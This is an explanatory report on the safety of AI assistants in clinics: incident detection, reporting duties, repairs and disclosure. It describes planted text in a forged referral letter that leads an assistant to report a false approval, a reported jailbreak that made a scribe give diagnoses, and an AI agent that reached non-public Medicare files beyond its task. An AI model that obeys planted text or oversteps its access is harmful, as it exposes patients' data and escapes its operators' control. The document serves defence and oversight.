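Delaying approval also harms patients. At one GP practice in Sussex, the number of people queuing on the telephone fell by 29% in a trial of an AI triage tool in the NHS App, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. The figure covers only one practice and comes from an announcement of the national rollout, which does not report how often the tool sent patients to the wrong service. Still, long telephone queues make it harder to get care, and counts of AI errors leave out patients who give up waiting.

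Suppose 40 callers a day give up trying to reach Larkfield, and the assistant could have dealt with half of them. Delaying the assistant by twelve weeks (60 working days) would leave about 1,200 requests unanswered. At CareConnect's failure rate of 8.2%, the assistant would have failed on about 98 of them. Many of those patients would have been no worse off than if they had given up on the telephone, but a patient given a wrong date might be.

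The same reasoning does not justify a hasty launch with broad access. In the earlier example, a system-level credential exposed up to 28,800 records in eight hours, and most of those patients would never have used the assistant, so they would bear the risk without benefiting. Larkfield can reduce the conflict between speed and safety by starting with patient-bound access and a low cap on changes. It could then accept a modest functional pass rate at first, but it should not accept any failure in the 32 access checks.

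Hospitals and suppliers have long argued against heavier regulation. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input*, for example, urges FDA not to create unintended barriers to decision support software. Slow approval can also lead people to hide their use of AI tools, as Imprivata's survey on unapproved tools suggests. But 73% of respondents in the Commission's research did not think current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026), drawing on patient feedback from 2025, suggests that AI in the NHS may be causing as many problems as it is meant to solve.

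Small clinics object that they cannot afford the experts. SSLMCs calls it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own clinical safety officer and recommends that the local NHS body fund and train a GP to do the job for several practices. Adversarial testers are probably even harder to find.

Sharing the work would solve much of this. If an adversarial test of one supplier's product cost £30,000 (an invented figure) and 100 clinics shared it, each would pay £300. The Commission has proposed a toolbox for assessing readiness and a collection of examples for providers to learn from, which would help with the paperwork. Clinics could also share scenarios for functional tests, since misreading "next Friday" causes the same problems at every clinic.

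A shared test covers only the configuration that the testers examined. Each clinic would still have to run the 32 checks on its own system, confirm which credential the assistant uses, and list every source of outside text that the model reads. A technician and a safety officer could probably do this in a day or two. A clinic that cannot spare that time can limit the assistant to questions about opening hours and parking, which require no access to patient records, and leave bookings to its staff.

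## Reporting incidents

Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. Suppose Larkfield has approved its assistant, and patients now make about 1,000 requests a day. On the night of Monday 2 November, the supplier installs a faulty update. When a patient cancels a visit or opens the referral letter that goes with it, the software now usually uses the access token of another patient who is on the portal at the same time. Because the token is valid, the EHR carries out any request that the token permits.

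By half past four on Tuesday, 40 patients have lost appointments they never asked to cancel. One woman who asked for her referral letter has read a stranger's instead, including his diagnosis.

### What the logs show

Most of the alerts that a clinic would think of first miss this fault.

| Signal | What it compares | Result on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Volume alert | Cancellations with the usual daily number | No alert |
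| Refused calls | Requests that the EHR turned down | No alert, because every token was valid |
| The assistant's own log | The user with the patient whose record was open | No mismatch |
| Login comparison | The portal's sign-in record with the EHR's log | 41 mismatches |
| Calls after cancellation texts | Patients who say they did not cancel | First call at 9:40 |

Patients normally cancel about 60 visits in a ten-hour day, and Larkfield's software pauses cancellations at 120. The count at half past four is 51, which is what staff would expect, because each wrong cancellation replaced a correct one. The assistant's log doesn't reveal the errors either, because the software takes the user's identity and the patient's from the same token, so the two always match.

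The portal keeps a separate record of who signed in to each session, and comparing it with the EHR's log exposes the fault within minutes. The comparison has to account for parents and carers, who are allowed to open another person's record. If they make 5% of the requests and the software doesn't account for them, it will raise 50 false alarms a day, and staff will soon stop reading the alarms.

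The transcripts show no error. A patient asks to cancel her visit, the tool returns a confirmation, the assistant tells her that her appointment is cancelled, and she leaves satisfied. A reviewer who reads only the conversation would mark it as a success. If Larkfield checks 60 of the day's 1,000 conversations, the sample has about a 91% chance of including at least one of the 40 wrong cancellations (1 − 0.96⁶⁰). But the reviewer will recognise it only by looking up who had signed in and whose visit was cancelled, and a weekly review may come days too late.

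Patients notice sooner because the clinic's software texts them when their visits are cancelled. The receptionist who takes the 9:40 call restores the visit and assumes the patient pressed the wrong button. Her colleagues do the same with later calls. Larkfield needs a simple rule, such as passing the third such call in a day to someone who can switch the assistant off.

Once the assistant is off, staff should preserve the logs and transcripts and write down when they learned of the fault, because several legal deadlines run from that moment. The clinic may also have to contact 82 people, more than first appears from the logs: the 40 patients who lost their visits, another 40 who wrongly believe they have cancelled theirs and will not turn up, and the two people involved in the letter.

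### Who reports, to whom and by when

Larkfield has no fixed country, so the same event can go through each legal system in turn.

| Rule and trigger | Who reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, breach of unsecured health information | Clinic | Affected patients | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery |
| HIPAA, fewer than 500 people | Clinic | US health department (HHS) | Within 60 days of the end of the calendar year of discovery |
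| HIPAA, 500 people or more | Clinic | HHS, and the media if more than 500 live in one state | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery |
| HIPAA, breach at a supplier | Supplier | Clinic | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery |
| GDPR and UK GDPR, breach likely to put people at risk | Clinic | Data protection authority | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible |
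| GDPR and UK GDPR, high risk to people | Clinic | Affected patients | Without undue delay |
| GDPR and UK GDPR, breach at a supplier | Supplier | Clinic | Without undue delay |
| NHS, event that harmed or could have harmed a patient | Clinic staff | Learn from patient safety events service | Promptly, with no fixed number of days |
| Medical device in the EU or Great Britain, serious incident | Manufacturer | Device regulator | 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration, 2 for a serious public health threat |
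| Medical device in the US, death or serious injury | Hospital or outpatient treatment facility | Manufacturer, and also FDA for a death | 10 working days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, serious incident with a high-risk system | Provider of the system | Market surveillance authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

HIPAA presumes that an unauthorised disclosure is a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that it compromised the information. That would be hard to show for the letter, since the woman read it. The replies to the other 40 users may also have revealed a stranger's department and appointment time. The clinic would therefore have to notify up to 41 affected patients by 2 January 2027 at the latest, and HHS by 1 March. State law can be stricter. California, for instance, gives licensed clinics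 and hospitals 15 business days.

HIPAA's 60-day period for reporting a breach starts when the clinic knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence, so a clinic that never compares its logs cannot postpone the deadline by saying it didn't know.

If planted text made the assistant cancel 40 visits without showing anyone's data to the wrong person, HIPAA's notification rules might not apply. The cancellations could still count as a breach under GDPR, whose definition of a personal data breach is wider and includes the accidental or unlawful alteration or loss of data.

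If the 72 hours start at half past four on Tuesday, a European clinic has until half past four on Friday 6 November to report. A cautious clinic would count from the 9:40 call. The clinic can send an incomplete report and add details later, which matters when the supplier is still looking for the cause. An NHS clinic would use the reporting tool in the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, which passes qualifying reports to the Information Commissioner's Office. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a 96-hour limit that would apply only to high-risk breaches, so hospitals in the EU should check whether the rules have changed.

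A data protection report doesn't replace an NHS safety report. The regulator told about the letter has no particular interest in the patient's three-week wait for a heart check, which is the kind of case the patient safety service exists to collect. If the wait causes her significant harm, the duty of candour also requires the provider to tell her what happened as soon as reasonably practicable.

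The device rules probably don't apply to Larkfield's assistant. If it also assessed symptoms and counted as a device, the manufacturer might have to report an incident in Europe before anyone fell ill, because the European definition of a serious incident includes incidents that might have led to serious harm. In the United States, the manufacturer generally has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, or five working days in certain urgent cases.

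The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. Because the July amendment postponed the rules for those systems, the duty appears to have little practical effect before December 2027. Even then, it would probably not apply to Larkfield, since ordinary appointment scheduling is unlikely to count as high-risk.

For a high-risk assistant, whether an incident must be reported would depend on the harm. A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A lawyer could argue that the letter infringed such an obligation, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. A patient's admission to hospital after a lost visit would make a stronger case, because the definition includes indirect harm. For AI systems that are medical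 devices, Article 73 requires reports only of the fundamental-rights incidents, and the device rules cover injuries.

### Voluntary reporting in the United States

American hospitals can also share incident reports voluntarily. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance that includes confidential reporting as one of its seven elements. Under this proposal, a hospital would record an AI incident in its ordinary safety system, remove details that identify patients and the hospital, and send the rest to an independent body that can warn others. That body could be a Patient Safety Organization, one of the federally listed groups that already collect confidential reports about medical errors.

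Larkfield's event would fit the guidance, which defines health AI broadly enough to include scheduling and gives a major drop in performance after an update as an example of a safety event. The guidance also covers near misses. But it advises hospitals to check administrative tools less often than tools that inform clinical decisions. A booking assistant would therefore be checked less often, although a lost cardiology appointment can harm a patient as much as bad clinical advice.

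The two organisations prefer voluntary reporting to avoid "stifling regulatory burden". Staff may well describe mistakes more frankly when the report cannot lead to a penalty. However, hospitals that detect the fewest incidents will also report the fewest, so few reports about a product could mean that it is safe or that hospitals are not detecting its faults.

It is unclear how much of this system was running in 2026. AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025) said that more guidance and a playbook would follow by the end of 2025. The guidance called CHAI's Health AI Registry "upcoming", but National Law Review describes it as already combining blinded safety reports from different organisations. There appears to be no public count of those reports. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (April 2026), a commentary in JAMA, still listed reporting as voluntary. Larkfield can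 send its account to a Patient Safety Organization today, but should not count on a warning from another clinic with the same fault.

### A breach in Ontario that the tool itself revealed

An Ontario hospital learned of a privacy breach when Otter, an AI scribe, emailed a summary of a meeting it had recorded to everyone on the invitation. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, describes how the breach happened. A physician had left the hospital in June 2023, but the meeting's organiser never removed his personal email address from the recurring invitation. In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own device. The tool found the invitation in his calendar and, on 23 September, joined a meeting about liver patients that he did not attend.

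The email also gave its 65 recipients access to a full transcript, which included the seven patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa presumes that at least one recipient alerted the hospital. If Otter had sent the summary only to the account holder, the hospital might never have found out.

The hospital asked the recipients to delete the email, and 53 replied that they had done so or had never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left. The hospital also told the physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he did not respond. Thirteen months after the meeting, the commissioner's office was still recommending that the hospital contact Otter directly. A hospital that approves an assistant should already have the supplier's emergency contact, but the Ontario hospital had never approved this tool.

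The hospital notified the commissioner and five of the seven patients on 17 December 2024, 85 days after the meeting. The other two patients had died. Neither GDPR nor HIPAA applied, but the hospital would have missed their deadlines of 72 hours and 60 days if it discovered the breach on the day of the meeting. The commissioner's eight recommendations cover containment, policy and access, for example by having the host admit each participant manually, but none addresses the delay in reporting.

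### The Medicare case

The Australian case shows what can happen when an outside company discovers an incident first. OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model without its usual safeguards, and one task was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI says it found no access to individual medical records. The case reveals little about how booking assistants fail, because neither a hospital nor a health agency had deployed the agent.

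| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent reached non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documented the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff found the email in a daily check | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 89 |
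| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of it | 93 |

The response to OpenAI's Medicare breach involved three delays that need different remedies. For up to 55 days, nobody at OpenAI had identified the breach, and Services Australia appears not to have noticed it either. After identifying it, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the agency, which took another five to confirm the weakness and shut the portal. The dates for the access and the email come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and most of the other details come from documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

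OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In its first email, OpenAI still said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. It later said that the model had retrieved some, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). By then, a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September had repeated the earlier version.

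An early report is likely to contain mistakes, but it lets the recipient start checking its own logs and passwords. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The sender should label such a report as provisional and correct it as soon as new facts emerge.

OpenAI had sent its warning to an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked the address once a day, and Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, said it also attracted hoaxes, according to *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* (Tom's Hardware). Services Australia then rated the incident's impact as "low". The agency may have been right about the harm to patients, but the rating did not reflect how unusual it was for an AI developer to report that its own agent had broken in.

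On 16 September OpenAI published six other incidents and a framework for reporting them. Tom's Hardware points out that the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a slower track, which could explain why the Australian breach was left out. Waiting to publish can protect an organisation that has not yet fixed a weakness, but it does not justify delaying a private warning to that organisation.

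In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Accepting it does not yet create a duty to report or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies reporting on time can expect some protection from penalties, though the government has not said how long they will have to report. Without that protection, a company may investigate less thoroughly because every discovery would expose it to a fine.

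### Incidents that no route collects

Suppose Larkfield's software had compared the login with the token and blocked every wrong cancellation. No patient would have lost a visit or seen a stranger's letter. The clinic would have had nothing to report under HIPAA, and GDPR would have required at most an entry in its own records. But the same update could be running at another clinic without the check. The NHS service and the American voluntary scheme both accept reports of near misses, though someone at Larkfield has to decide that a blocked request is worth reporting. Clinics should always report a run of blocked requests after an update.

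Other incidents reach a reporting system without any sign that AI was involved. A receptionist who restores an appointment may record "appointment cancelled in error", which is accurate but doesn't show whether the assistant or a clerk made the mistake. Even when people recognise that AI was involved, they may classify the incident too broadly. The public AI Incident Database files the Ontario letter under an entry about transcription services leaking workplace conversations, so a search for hospital incidents could easily miss it. Hospitals could add a question to their incident form asking whether an assistant took, proposed or described the action. If so, software can attach the assistant's version number and the log entry.

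The supplier is best placed to see rare faults. If a fault affects 1 request in 10,000, a clinic with 1,000 requests a day will see a case about once every ten days and will probably blame a member of staff. A supplier with 100 such clinics will see about ten cases a day. GDPR and HIPAA require the supplier to notify a clinic when a breach involves its data, but neither gives the supplier a general duty to warn every other customer using the same version. The supplier may also worry that a warning will cost it sales.

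Larkfield's contract should therefore require the supplier to report, within one working day, any serious fault found at another clinic, without naming that clinic. A central registry could report these faults when suppliers don't, provided its blinded reports keep the product's name and version. Removing those details would protect the supplier as well as the hospital and make it much harder to connect two cases.

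A hospital can't rely on contracts to get incidents reported when the assistant belongs to the patient, or when a developer finds that its agent has entered the systems of a hospital it has never dealt with. Many consumer health apps fall outside HIPAA, although a separate Federal Trade Commission breach rule covers some of them. A hospital can at least publish a security address that someone checks every day, and give that person authority to call the head of security at once. Researchers who find a weakness could use the same address.

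## Repairing faults and checking the repair

Larkfield's patients lost 40 appointments because of a fault in ordinary software, which attached one patient's access token to another patient's request. The model did not cause this, so new instructions to it would not have helped. The supplier can go back to the previous version the same evening, then add a check that compares the login with the token before every call.

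Faults in which planted text deceives the model are harder to repair. For example, a forged referral letter might cause the assistant to tell the cardiology desk that a doctor has approved an urgent visit. Five possible repairs are listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Repair | Who can make it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | The supplier, or the clinic if it controls the instructions | The same request in other words |
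| Filter on incoming text | Usually the supplier | Wordings that the filter does not recognise, and genuine letters that it blocks |
| Retrained or replaced model | The model's developer can retrain it, and the supplier can choose another | A lower success rate that is still above zero, and new ordinary errors |
| Narrower permission | The clinic, the supplier or the record vendor | Misuse of whatever the assistant may still do |
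| Removed tool | The clinic or the supplier | Misleading replies, and more work for staff |

The supplier could change the prompt in minutes to tell the model never to report an approval it has read in a letter. That may well stop this letter from working, but a sender who phrases the claim differently could still succeed.

Referral letters are particularly hard to filter because genuine ones are full of requests. A family doctor may ask the clinic to arrange a heart scan and see the patient soon. A strict filter holds back such letters, but if the supplier relaxes it, more planted text reaches the model.

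Most suppliers that rent a model cannot retrain it themselves. Heidi, an Australian company whose software drafts notes from consultations, started with rented models. It then built its own because of speed, cost and the rented models' poor fit with clinical work, according to Computer Weekly's *Aussie AI health-tech Heidi aims to cure clinical burnout*. A company with its own model can repair it directly, but also has to check what else the retraining changed.

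Narrowing the messaging tool's permission is the first repair on the list that does not depend on the letter's wording. Larkfield's tool would then be able to report an approval only when a doctor has entered one in the EHR. A letter might still cause the assistant to send the wrong standard message, but not a false approval. Removing the tool would stop the false messages altogether, but patients would then have to ring the desk.

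It makes sense to change the prompt today and the permission next week, as long as nobody closes the case after the first step.

In a New Zealand breach that did not involve AI, hackers entered the patient portal Manage My Health with valid stolen logins and copied documents from thousands of other patients' accounts. The breach affected 99,416 people, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Executive summary of Manage My Health phase one report* (2026). Resetting the stolen passwords would have shut out those hackers, but it would not have removed the underlying weakness. Anyone with another stolen password could have done the same thing if one patient's login could still open other patients' documents.

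### From switch-off to restored access

The order of the steps matters, because a hurried repair can destroy the evidence that would show whether it worked.

1. **Restrict the affected tools.** The clinic also cancels the access tokens already in use, since hiding a tool from the model does not end a token's validity.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff save the logs, the transcripts, any planted letter and the version numbers of the model, prompt and tools. They also move the letter to where the assistant cannot read it, and search other files for copies.
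3. **Reproduce the fault, then repair it.** Testers make the old version fail on invented patients first. If they cannot, a clean result after the repair means little.
4. **Repeat the functional tests.** The repair may have broken something that used to work.
5. **Attack the repaired system afresh.** Testers use new wordings and other entry points as well as the reported example, and they adapt to what they see.
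6. **Restore access in steps.** The assistant goes back to an earlier stage of approval, such as 50 booking changes a day.
7. **Tell other customers.** The supplier sends a first warning as soon as it confirms the fault and a second when the repair has passed its tests.

What to switch off depends on the fault. With the token fault, every tool that acts on a patient's data is suspect, so only the search for free slots could safely stay on. With the forged letter, the clinic could turn off messages and keep bookings. MediMap, a platform for managing medicines in New Zealand, took its whole service offline after it found unauthorised activity. Care homes and hospices use it to prescribe and give medicines, so a shutdown affects patients directly. Douglass, acting chief information officer for digital services at Health New Zealand (Health NZ), the national health service, said that MediMap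 was solely responsible for its platform's security. MediMap therefore has to make the repair, but care homes still need a paper procedure for giving medicines while the platform is offline.

Reproducing a fault can take more thought than fixing it. Larkfield's token fault appeared only when two patients were on the portal at the same time. A test suite that runs invented patients one at a time would pass both before and after the repair, so it couldn't show whether the repair had worked.

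The number of clean tests needed depends on how often the fault occurred before the repair. The table shows how many tests give an unrepaired system less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

| Fault | Share of cases before the repair | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong token | 40 of 51 cancellations | 2 |
| Planted letter that works occasionally | 2% | About 150 |
| Rare booking error | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

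The first row assumes that the tests recreate Tuesday's conditions. All three counts rule out only a repair that did nothing. If a changed prompt had cut the letter's success rate from 2% to 1%, there would still be about a 22% chance that all 150 tries would fail, and the clinic might mistake a partial repair for a complete one. For the rare error, Larkfield would take a month to receive 30,000 requests, so reading the corrected code is probably better evidence than waiting.

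Testers need to compare functional results from before and after the repair scenario by scenario. Suppose an assistant passed 624 of 680 scenarios before the repair and 612 afterwards. The pass rate fell from 91.8% to 90.0%, which could easily be chance. But the individual results might show that 15 scenarios that used to pass now fail, while only 3 that used to fail now pass. If the repair had made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Testers should then look at what the 15 have in common. If the repair was a stricter filter, for example, they may all involve a genuine letter.

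Only the supplier knows who else runs the faulty version. In the Manage My Health case, the company identified which general practices had affected patients, while Health NZ was still waiting to hear when the company would notify them. A useful warning lists the faulty version, the conditions under which the fault appears and the tool to switch off until the system is repaired. It should leave out the text of a planted letter, which someone could reuse against customers who have not yet repaired their systems.

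### Changes the hospital did not order

Larkfield's fault began with an update that nobody at the clinic had asked for. The model can also change without anyone at the clinic asking. Developers often offer a model under a general name, which points to the current version, and a dated name, which points to one fixed version. Using the dated name, called version pinning, means that the tests and the live service use the same model.

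Pinning fixes only the model, so the supplier can still change the prompt, the filter or the tools. It would not have prevented the token fault. It also delays improvements, including better resistance to planted text. Developers eventually retire old versions, so a pinned model must be replaced before its retirement date.

A clinic can work out how much notice it needs from its own procedures. Suppose Larkfield needs one week for functional tests of a new model, two for adversarial tests, two for repairs, and six for the stage with capped booking changes. That makes eleven weeks, or 77 days. If the developer gives the supplier 60 days' notice and the supplier passes it on at once, the clinic is 17 days short. It would have to shorten its tests or run without the assistant for a while.

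The contract should therefore state a notice period, at least 77 days in this example, and require the supplier to pin the model and record its version in every log entry. Urgent security repairs need an exception because eleven weeks is too long to wait for them. The supplier could install them at once, tell the clinic the same day and let it switch off the affected tool until the retest.

Suppliers also need to give notice of new functions, because these may change which rules apply. Lyrebird Health's *TGA regulation and AI scribes* advises practices to ask how a supplier will tell them about updates that could affect clinical behaviour. Lyrebird competes with Heidi, but it is fair to ask either company this. In Britain, a scribe that places orders without a clinician's review is a medical device, according to MHRA (2026), so an update that removes the review step could bring a scribe under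 medical device regulation.

Clinics can also look for unannounced changes. Larkfield could choose 50 scenarios that the assistant has passed in every repeated run and replay them each night on invented patients. Several failures in one night would suggest something has changed. This nightly test would catch ordinary errors sooner than it would catch a new vulnerability to attack.

The FDA has a more formal arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without new submissions. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

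Larkfield's booking assistant is probably not a device, but the clinic and its supplier could write a similar plan into their contract.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Corrected wording in a standard message | Notice on the day |
| New version of the same model | All 32 access checks pass, and functional and attack results are no worse than before |
| Model from another developer | The same, followed by a return to capped changes |
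| New tool or new source of outside text | Outside the plan, so the clinic approves it from the start |

The comparison with the FDA's plans is limited because a device manufacturer makes its own changes and can describe them in advance. A supplier that rents a model often does not know what the model's developer will alter, so its plan has to rely more on testing the changed model.

### The Heidi dispute

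In March 2026 Mindgard, the security-testing company that had also examined Doctronic, said it had bypassed the restrictions on Heidi's scribe, which New Zealand's emergency departments were already using. RNZ (2025) reported that Health NZ had bought an initial 1,000 licences for a national rollout after trials in two regions. RNZ later reported the health minister's announcement that every emergency department had access. By the time of the dispute, 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff were using the tool.

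Mindgard said that it had only typed text into the scribe and that a technically minded clinician could probably do the same. Afterwards the tool offered diagnoses, which it is not meant to do, and gave dangerous instructions unrelated to note-taking. Mindgard's Jim Nightingale argued that doctors may trust a scribe more than a general chatbot because their hospital has approved it, and so may gradually start asking it for diagnoses.

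Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, rejected the conclusion, arguing that the user had to deliberately manipulate the tool in their own session and then choose to act on the answer. He called this "a known property of large language models, not a vulnerability in Heidi's product". He said that Heidi had found the issue and prepared fixes before Mindgard contacted it, and that no patient data was exposed. He also warned that overstated findings make companies less willing to deal openly with researchers.

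Health NZ agreed with Heidi. Its director of digital innovation and AI, Sonny Taite, called the finding a "minor issue" confined to an isolated test session, according to the Otago Daily Times. He said it had not affected Health NZ's systems or put patient information at risk, and that it showed the safeguards were working. That last claim is hard to accept in full because the restriction on diagnosis failed, though the separation between sessions may well have worked.

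Both companies had something to gain from their accounts, because Mindgard sells the kind of test it described and Heidi had a national contract to protect. They hardly disagree on the main facts, since neither claims that anyone obtained a patient's data.

The Daily Perspective's *Doctors' AI assistants vulnerable to manipulation through simple tricks* (2026) reports a separate criticism from an unnamed expert on AI regulation at the University of Canterbury, who objected that the flaw came to light only after a national rollout and months of consideration by Health NZ. The article is weak evidence, because an AI system wrote it under an invented byline. It also reports Welsh as saying that Heidi found the flaw in December 2025, a month after the rollout was approved. If that is right, Heidi's reply that it found the problem first does not answer the criticism, because Heidi still found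 it after approval.

Health NZ's *Generative AI and large language models* says that the service endorsed the enterprise version of the scribe after privacy and security reviews and a review by its AI expert group. Even careful reviews of this kind may not include adversarial testing. A few days of such testing before the rollout would probably have found what Mindgard found, and Health NZ could then have taken that into account when deciding whether to go ahead.

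The Daily Perspective also reports a suspicion that the repair stops only the exact text Mindgard used, but does not make clear who raised it. A retest with new wordings would show whether this is true, but neither company appears to have published one.

### Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability

Welsh is right that prompts can make every language model disregard its instructions to some extent. If that alone counted as a vulnerability, every product with a language model would have it, and a list of vulnerabilities would not help a hospital decide which product to repair first.

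A more useful test is whether someone can obtain data or perform actions they have no right to. The publicly recorded Copilot flaw clearly meets this test, because an outsider's email could extract a company's private data. On the published facts, the Heidi finding does not meet it, because the user attacked only their own session and got text they could have obtained elsewhere.

The finding still matters because a scribe's exemption from device rules can depend on its not giving diagnoses. In Australia, software that only generates notes, summaries or letters falls outside the rules of the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), according to newsGP's *'Little oversight': officials air AI scribe worries*. The same article cites a TGA report in which users said that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments. The article doesn't suggest that the users had manipulated anything, so ordinary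 use may cause more trouble here than deliberate attacks.

The Otago Daily Times noted Australian media reports that the TGA was reviewing Heidi. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) says the TGA is moving to enforcement against companies whose scribes operate as medical devices without approval. That statement concerns a group of suppliers and is not a finding against Heidi.

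Welsh's argument will also be harder to make for newer products. In September Heidi announced a version that does administrative work around a visit as well as documenting the visit, according to The Queenslander's *Heidi II puts agents to work on visit admin* (2026). Lagonsin (2026), in *Heidi raises US$340M to expand AI agents in healthcare*, calls these supervised tasks, so a person presumably still checks them. But if such an agent reads letters from outside, someone other than the doctor using it could manipulate it, and the manipulation may change a record instead of producing a paragraph on a screen.

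A finding that passes the test needs a public record. The best-known catalogue is CVE, in which each vulnerability has a number that customers, suppliers and researchers can refer to. Approved organisations assign the numbers, and an approved supplier normally assigns them for its own products. The supplier knows the product best, but it also has a reason to decide that a flaw doesn't count as a vulnerability. Researchers therefore need a way to ask an independent body to review a refusal.

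For an assistant like Larkfield's, the record should name the product, even when the weakness comes from the model. The same model may be used to answer questions about parking at one hospital and to cancel operations at another. If the record named only the model, neither hospital would know which product to switch off.

### What Heidi promises researchers

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a weakness privately to the supplier and publishing it after an agreed time for repair. Heidi's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) sets out this process for its products. The first version is dated March, the month of the dispute, and Heidi added rules for testers in June.

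The policy covers prompt injection and manipulation of the model, as well as conventional flaws such as one user opening another's records. The June rules call AI vulnerabilities "first-class security issues" and invite reports of bypassed restrictions that could matter in a clinic. A report like Mindgard's would therefore be in scope today, whether or not Welsh would call the problem a "vulnerability".

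Heidi promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, follow the rules and hold back publication. It aims to confirm receipt of a report and assess it within five business days. Heidi and the researcher then agree a date for the repair, at most 90 days after Heidi confirms receipt unless both want longer. If Heidi does not respond in the first five business days, the researcher can publish after giving another five business days' notice. Any payment to the researcher is at Heidi's discretion.

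Some limits protect patients. Researchers may use only their own accounts, must avoid real patients' data and must stop once they have confirmed a flaw. Other limits reduce what a test can show. The rules forbid automated or high-volume prompting, so an outsider could not easily make the 150 attempts needed to check a repair against an attack that works 2% of the time. They also exclude connections to other companies' systems, which could include a booking assistant's link to the electronic health record (EHR). A researcher might also need permission from the hospital and the record vendor to test that link.

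The policy excludes tests on the live system without written permission, whereas the June rules allow manual tests there from a researcher's own account. A careful researcher would ask for permission anyway. The June rules give examples for each severity level, but none involves a manipulated model, so it is hard to predict how Heidi would rate a false dose in a note.

The 90-day limit suits a fault that can be repaired completely, such as a missing ownership check. When the repair is a better prompt or filter, the supplier may meet the deadline while the assistant remains open to a reworded attack, which the published report could help somebody find. In such cases the researcher and the supplier could agree to publish the attack's consequence and success rate but not its wording.

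By 27 July, 11 people had submitted valid reports, according to Heidi's *Security Researcher Acknowledgments* (2026). The page doesn't describe what they found, and the policy doesn't commit Heidi to telling hospitals about repaired flaws. A hospital that wants to know whether any of the reports concerned the AI features, and how Heidi tested the repairs, should ask during contract negotiations.
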